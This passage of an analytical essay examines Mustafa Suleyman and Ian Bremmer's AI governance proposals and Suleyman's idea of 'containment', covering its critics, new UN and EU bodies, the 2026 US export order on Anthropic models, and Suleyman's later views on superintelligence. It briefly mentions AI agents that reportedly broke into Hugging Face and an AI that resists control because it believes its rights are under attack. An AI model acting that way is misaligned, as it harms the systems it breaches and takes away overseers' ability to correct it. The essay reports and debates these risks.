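At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Suleyman and Bremmer that they had ignored almost a decade of work on AI governance by the G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Suleyman apologised and joked that his co-author was terrible at research. Bremmer replied more seriously that he knew of the earlier work, but national leaders had not treated it as a priority, and now AI came up in every conversation he had with them. His reply explains why 2023 was a good moment to act, but not why governance should start "from scratch", as the article proposes, when there were already agreed principles to build on.

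Toner thought existing US agencies, such as those for aviation safety and medical devices, should each handle AI in their own field. She said governments should give these agencies the money and expertise they need, then look for the gaps, and that a single agency for every AI problem was "never going to work". Suleyman strongly agreed. He had already said that existing regulators could make a lot of progress, and that new ideas were needed mainly for AI that acts autonomously or improves its own code.

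That is a substantial retreat from the article, in which Suleyman criticises people for "shoehorning AI into existing or historical governance frameworks". The positions can be combined if national agencies regulate particular uses and international bodies deal with the most dangerous models, but the new institutions would then have a much smaller job than Suleyman suggests there.

One World Trust's *Beyond the Paradox* supports all five principles and describes the three institutions as worth serious consideration. But the trust, a British charity concerned with global governance, sees several gaps. It fears that giving companies a role in governing AI could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself. Bremmer and Suleyman also warn of this, but they offer little protection against it apart from the states' veto. Suleyman had an interest in the proposal,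 since he ran one of the companies that would be invited to take part. Bremmer told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that he was "not super comfortable" with companies and governments ruling together, and that he accepted it only because there was no time for anything better.

The trust also asks who would enforce the rules and why the plan has no overarching convention to connect the institutions. It suggests the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a precedent. The criticism is fair, because the plan is supposed to have no gaps and three separate bodies could easily leave some. However, states could take years to negotiate and ratify a convention, and the article's main criticism is that governments are too slow.

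History is another reason for caution. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay on AI and international law, recounts campaigns in the first half of the twentieth century to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. Campaigners argued that such powerful technologies both required a new world order and made one possible. Governments rejected the most ambitious plans and kept their air forces and bombs, but more modest oversight of civil aviation and atomic energy followed. This suggests that a scientific panel is a more realistic goal than a board that can censor the internet.

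### Has AI developed outside government?

Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that "the AI revolution will take place outside government". They predicted that, for at least the next few years, a handful of businesses would largely determine AI's path, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did.

Suleyman was right that private companies, more than governments, would build AI. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares roughly $3.3 billion of US government spending on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. But governments have become much more active in deciding who may use AI models.

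In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is very close to the scientific body they proposed. The Assembly appointed 40 experts to it, who serve in a personal capacity. One World Trust had warned that the IPCC's reporting would be too slow for AI, and the panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief, which appeared in September and examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

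The panel has no power to restrain anyone. Its reports inform governments without prescribing policies, and its mandate excludes military AI, which is central to the US-China rivalry. Its findings also support the idea of the paradox. When the panel released its first report in July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

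The EU has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that models would advance beyond recognition by the time the law applied in full. They did, but the Commission's powers cover the newer models too. It is too early to say how well it will use them.

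The strongest evidence against their forecast is the US government's order of 12 June 2026 that Anthropic stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models. These were Fable 5, which the company had released widely that week, and the more advanced Mythos 5, which was still tightly restricted. The order came in the afternoon, and Anthropic announced the same day that both models were offline, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Because the order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own staff, the company disabled the models for all customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

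The two sides disagreed about the reason for the order. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said the order had not specified any security concern. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be available only to a small set of US companies at the government's request, according to FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

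Washington could act within hours because it used export controls, which required no new legislation. Bremmer and Suleyman had expected governments to be slow because they were thinking of laws and treaties. But acting this quickly left the rules unclear. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes what followed as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. By August, the administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework but would not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Without seeing the framework, companies cannot follow it and citizens cannot judge whether the state is keeping its side of the grand bargain.

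The order also worked only because Anthropic could switch its models off. Nobody could have switched off an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Although governments have shown that they can control companies, they have not shown that they can control downloaded copies of a model.

Bremmer had revised his view by 2025. He wrote that states had pushed back with export bans and industrial policy, and that the result was a "messy hybrid" in which American technology leaders were gaining influence over the state while China's companies served the Communist Party. The events of June 2026 fit his description of the US poorly, since the US government was overruling one of the country's leading AI companies. Segal thinks the US has still not settled whether companies or the state should govern AI.

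Neither answer would give most other countries much control. Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that these countries' access to frontier AI would depend on their relations with a few powerful companies and states, and in June 2026 foreign users lost two leading models because of a decision in Washington. AI strengthened one state relative to others in this case, as Suleyman's essay predicted, but it did so because the US had authority over a company with a scarce product. The essay instead expects power to shift because AI is cheap and available to all.

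## What containment means and whether it can work

Suleyman defines containment differently from text to text. In the TIME essay, it is only a programme for managing AI, while The Coming Wave's glossary sets a stricter standard: the ability to monitor, control and even close down a technology. A government that passed a long AI law would meet the first definition, but it might still be unable to close a technology down.

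Suleyman (2024) gave a fuller account of containment in *Containment for AI*, published in Foreign Affairs that January. He describes it as "interlinked and mutually reinforcing technical, cultural, legal, and political mechanisms" that keep society in control of AI. These include regulation, safety engineering and new forms of company ownership. He wants them both to limit AI's spread and to deal with the consequences when it spreads anyway.

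Those are two different goals, as his remarks on aviation show. In the Foreign Affairs article, he lists planes among the technologies that spread widely. But in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview from September 2023, he cited today's "unbelievably safe" aircraft as a success for containment and credited strict licensing. Regulators made planes safe without stopping their spread. Whether containment is possible therefore depends a great deal on which goal is meant.

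### What Suleyman takes from Kennan

The word "containment" comes from the Cold War. In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a 5,000-word telegram. As Shapiro recounts, Kennan warned that Soviet communism was inherently expansionist and urged the US to resist its attempts to gain influence. Containment then defined American foreign policy for forty years.

Suleyman wants an effort on the scale of the Cold War containment of the Soviet Union, which lasted a generation and combined law, treaties, economics and culture. He thinks technology expands by default, much as the architects of that policy thought Soviet power did. But he says that containing AI means seeking a balance of power "between humans and their tools", not a contest with a rival power. He would seal off rogue AI malware and engineered pathogens, but not AI in general. His aim is to keep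 the technology safe while leaving people able, "at the limit", to say no.

The analogy is much weaker without an enemy. Shapiro points out that people adopt AI and synthetic biology willingly because they promise wealth and cures. A forty-year policy is easier to sustain against something voters fear than against something they want. Kennan was also advising a single government, while Suleyman needs many governments and companies to act together.

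### The ten steps

The book ends with ten steps towards containment, which Mitcham and Fuchs summarise in order:

1. Fund much more safety research, through an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety.
2. Audit AI systems to check that the safety measures work.
3. Slow development to buy time, perhaps with export controls.
4. Get critics to build the technology themselves.
5. Make companies pursue a social purpose alongside profit.
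6. Have governments build technology, set standards and develop their own expertise.
7. Agree on international limits, with a treaty comparable to those on nuclear weapons.
8. Win the commitment of everyone who works on frontier technologies.
9. Build public movements that demand containment.
10. Make all these measures reinforce one another.

Most of the steps would make AI safer without stopping its spread. The third is the main exception, and a treaty could be another.

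Suleyman had already tried the fifth step, and the account he gave 80,000 Hours is discouraging. He and his colleagues spent two years setting up a nine-member outside ethics board at Google, which could advise but not block anything. Campaigners objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Several members left, and the board collapsed within a week. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then lost interest in a plan to make DeepMind a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. Suleyman said he was "really stuck" when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked what labs could realistically do instead to get more input from society.

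He also saw difficulties with audits, because academics who inspected a lab's models might later take what they learned to a competitor. He preferred professional security testers, who have a commercial reason to keep secrets and could still say publicly whether a company met a standard.

### Does "must" imply "can"?

Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book supports the claim that containment is not possible, before Suleyman concludes that it must be possible. Peter McCluskey's *Book review*, published on LessWrong, quotes a sentence in which Suleyman grants that there is "compelling evidence" against containment but says that "temperamentally" he remains an optimist.

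Needing something does not make it available. A patient with a fatal illness needs a cure, and there may not be one. But the need can still justify looking. Suppose that p is the chance that an attempt at containment succeeds, B is the harm it would then prevent, and C is what the attempt costs. The attempt is worthwhile if

p × B > C

A worse potential catastrophe increases the benefit of containment but doesn't change its chance of success. So "must" is a reason to try even when the odds are poor, but not a reason to expect success. It doesn't justify every measure either, because containment means losing some freedom as well as spending money.

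Suleyman looks to history for evidence about p. In *Containment for AI*, he notes that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 some fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after inventing the first practical automobile, but a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. These figures show that useful machines are hard to stop. They are weaker evidence of whether people can control the harm, since drivers now need licences and new cars have to meet safety standards. However, those rules developed over decades, and Suleyman expects AI to spread much faster.

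Nuclear weapons are the most difficult case for his argument. He concedes that only the US has used them in war, twice in 1945, and that arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. But he calls them "a very partial and uneasy exception" because thousands of warheads remain, more states want them, and there have been many accidents and close calls. In 2017, for example, nuclear materials disappeared from a US government employee's car.

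Aviation would also fail by that standard, since it counts any near miss as a failure. Nuclear weapons look reasonably well contained by the glossary's standard, since governments monitor them and have cut their numbers. Suleyman cannot fairly judge nuclear weapons by the stricter standard and aviation by the more lenient one.

The nuclear precedent offers only limited hope for containing AI, though, because a bomb requires scarce material and large plants that inspectors can find. Suleyman told Axios that AI has a physical side too, since it runs on chips and fibre-optic cables, and that the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". This argument is strong for the training of frontier models and for models that companies run on their own computers, but weak for downloaded copies.

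Containment in the aviation sense therefore looks possible for much of AI. It is not enough where a single failure could be catastrophic, as with an engineered virus. Even if most uses were safe, the worst one could still cause a catastrophe, so someone would have to limit who has access to the technology.

### Vague rules and a missing "we"

McCluskey writes that he could only guess what Suleyman meant by containment. He complains that the book has only one sentence on avoiding autonomy and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. He says readers cannot tell whether this matters more than keeping AI out of elections, and he finds little about which rules would be easiest to enforce.

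When 80,000 Hours asked Suleyman which commitments should become law, he ranked audits of model size first, then limits on dangerous abilities such as bioweapons coaching, then a ban on electioneering. He left out autonomy and self-improvement, although he had said earlier in the interview that they should give people pause. These priorities make sense only if he was right that misuse was the immediate danger and that runaway systems were about ten years away.

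Mitcham and Fuchs ask who would carry out the steps. They note that Suleyman's "we" sometimes means himself and Bhaskar, sometimes AI researchers, sometimes the West and sometimes all of humanity. Suleyman admits in the book that no functional "we" exists and replies, "let's build one". In *Containment for AI*, he points to the demand for green products, which has pushed companies and governments to act. This is a fair example of a movement changing behaviour, but Shapiro's observation in September 2023 that July had been the hottest month on record makes it a sobering one.

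They also reject the comparison with Apollo. They cite the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty, and say that AI safety, like poverty, is a problem with no agreed solution. McCluskey adds that a single large project could discourage new approaches when nobody knows who is asking the right questions. He thinks such a project might suit areas where researchers roughly agree on what they want, such as interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The best defence of Suleyman is that he may mean Apollo's budget more than its structure, in which case governments could spend as much on many competing teams.

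Suleyman proposes that AI companies spend 20% of their research budgets on safety, but Shapiro sees no reason why they would divert money from getting products to market. Shapiro says that banning AI in political advertisements would violate the First Amendment, and that Suleyman does not explain how anyone would enforce a treaty. He particularly dislikes a passage in which Suleyman accepts "real censorship, possibly beyond national borders".

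Licensing would address part of this. If a company needs a licence to operate, as an airline does, safety spending becomes a condition of doing business. On elections, Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that large providers could forbid electioneering in their terms of service, and the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. But neither measure would bind a developer in a country that refuses to take part, so Shapiro's point about the treaty still applies.

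Shapiro also asks why AI could not solve containment if, as Suleyman believes, it will solve climate change. An important difference is that engineers can test a new battery without trusting the AI that designed it, while a containment plan is harder to rely on when it comes from the system that needs containing.

### Open release and concentrated power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to stop AI's spread concentrates power. If only licensed companies may have powerful models, those companies and the governments that license them gain power over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, is a better aim.

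Suleyman accepts this danger, and told 80,000 Hours that centralised power brings a threat of authoritarianism that is "equally bad". His 2024 definition of containment also covers dealing with the consequences of spread, which includes much of resilience. The remaining disagreement is about priorities, and the right ones probably depend on the harm. After a cyberattack, a company can restore its files from backups and repair the flaw. Vaccines and early detection would help against an engineered virus, but they cannot reverse the deaths it has already caused, so the case for limiting access is stronger there.

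The dispute is sharpest over open-weight models. Suleyman wanted limits on future models, perhaps 100 to 10,000 times larger than those of 2023, but did not want to ban the existing ones. In the same interview, he said that Meta's release of Llama 2 had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe and that it was good to have such models available. He judged a release by how much risk it adds to what people can already find on the web. Someone had compared such limits to stopping the rain by catching it in your hands. Suleyman called that "a very good rebuttal" but still thought people needed to discuss the issue.

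The test is sensible because it ties limits to evidence about particular models. His timing is less convincing. He described the danger as "naive open source" in twenty years, yet he expected companies to train models 1,000 times larger within three years. By the second estimate, governments needed rules by about 2026. He also expected open models to trail the frontier by two or three years. They have stayed much closer, so governments have had far less time to prepare than he thought.

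### Can a builder of AI urge restraint?

Limits on open models would help companies that sell closed ones, and Suleyman ran one, Inflection. He conceded to 80,000 Hours that this was "a bit of a total conflict of interest" and hoped others would make the argument too. Listeners had criticized him more broadly for asking in his book for ways to slow AI down while Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and planning to train models 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months.

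Suleyman replied that the spread of power was the main threat, and that training a larger chatbot was not dangerous in itself. He said that other companies would build these models whether or not he did. By taking part, he could test safety methods on the latest systems and influence policy, as when Inflection and six other companies agreed on voluntary commitments with the White House.

Experience building AI is useful, and a conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Wiblin, who has no AI company, agreed with Suleyman about open release. But every lab can say that its own restraint would change nothing, and if they all act on that belief, the race continues. This reasoning is a much better argument for binding rules for everyone than for building another supercomputer. McCluskey makes the related complaint that the fourth step's advice to critics, to go and advance AI, relies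 on controversial assumptions that Suleyman doesn't adequately explain.

### From misuse to runaway AI

In 2023 Suleyman mainly wanted to keep powerful AI away from people who would misuse it. He told 80,000 Hours that the obsession with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, had been a "seismic distraction" in policy debates, and he said Inflection was not trying to build it. He still wanted ten times as many people working on misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend.

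Suleyman became head of Microsoft AI in March 2024, and in November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team there that he would lead. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines "contain" as "secure and control" and applies it to a system that keeps getting smarter than people. Aligning such a system means making it care enough about humans not to harm them. Suleyman writes that every lab and government would have to both contain and align these systems in perpetuity, and that he had met nobody with "a reassuring answer" to how they could do so.

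He proposed a "humanist" superintelligence that would serve people, focus on particular fields such as medicine and have limited autonomy. A medical system is easier to contain than one that can do anything, but his first example was an AI companion that helps everyone learn, act and be productive, which is not a narrow field. He has also called artificial superintelligence an "anti-goal", according to The Hans India's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman Warns AI Superintelligence Could Slip Beyond Human Control*. The two positions are consistent only if the humanist version stays within real limits.

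Microsoft had commercial reasons to like the idea. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described Microsoft's superintelligence team as part of an effort to catch up with competitors. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* pointed out that the company wants to automate complex office work, which requires AI that stays fully under human control.

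Part of the shift was a change in Suleyman's forecast. In 2023 he had said that autonomy and self-improvement could make the ten-year danger arrive sooner, and LatestLY reported that by January 2026 he was urging companies to put containment before alignment. But the newer meaning of containment leaves out much of the TIME essay's problem. The essay's "lone wolf" would want an AI that reliably obeys its user, so somebody also has to decide which users and requests the AI should refuse.

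In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had drawn attention to the risks, Suleyman called for leading labs to coordinate. He said this meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*), but declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. Executives at AI companies had warned that a joint slowdown without the government's consent might break US antitrust law.

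Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models on the same day. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document will guide development from 2027. It sets out a chain of command and constraints on what models may do. Two days later, Suleyman criticised Anthropic for training its model Claude to expect that it may be conscious. Constantin (2026), in *We must not sleepwalk*, reports his argument that an AI that believed its rights were under attack could become impossible to control. Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic and a customer that wants to stop paying for its models.

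Suleyman gave his firmest statement in an Axios interview on 30 November 2026: "if we can't align it we should not build it". He said companies should "stop entirely" in that case, as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). A year earlier, he had told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might "run away from us" (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025).

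This is very different from his 2023 argument that abstaining would change nothing. Suleyman wrote in 2025 that nobody knew how to guarantee a superintelligence was safe, so a strict reading of his rule would forbid building one until somebody does. A looser reading would let each company decide that its own model is aligned enough, which is why outside evaluators matter. He told Herrera that labs had discussed such evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral third party and agree on what it would do.
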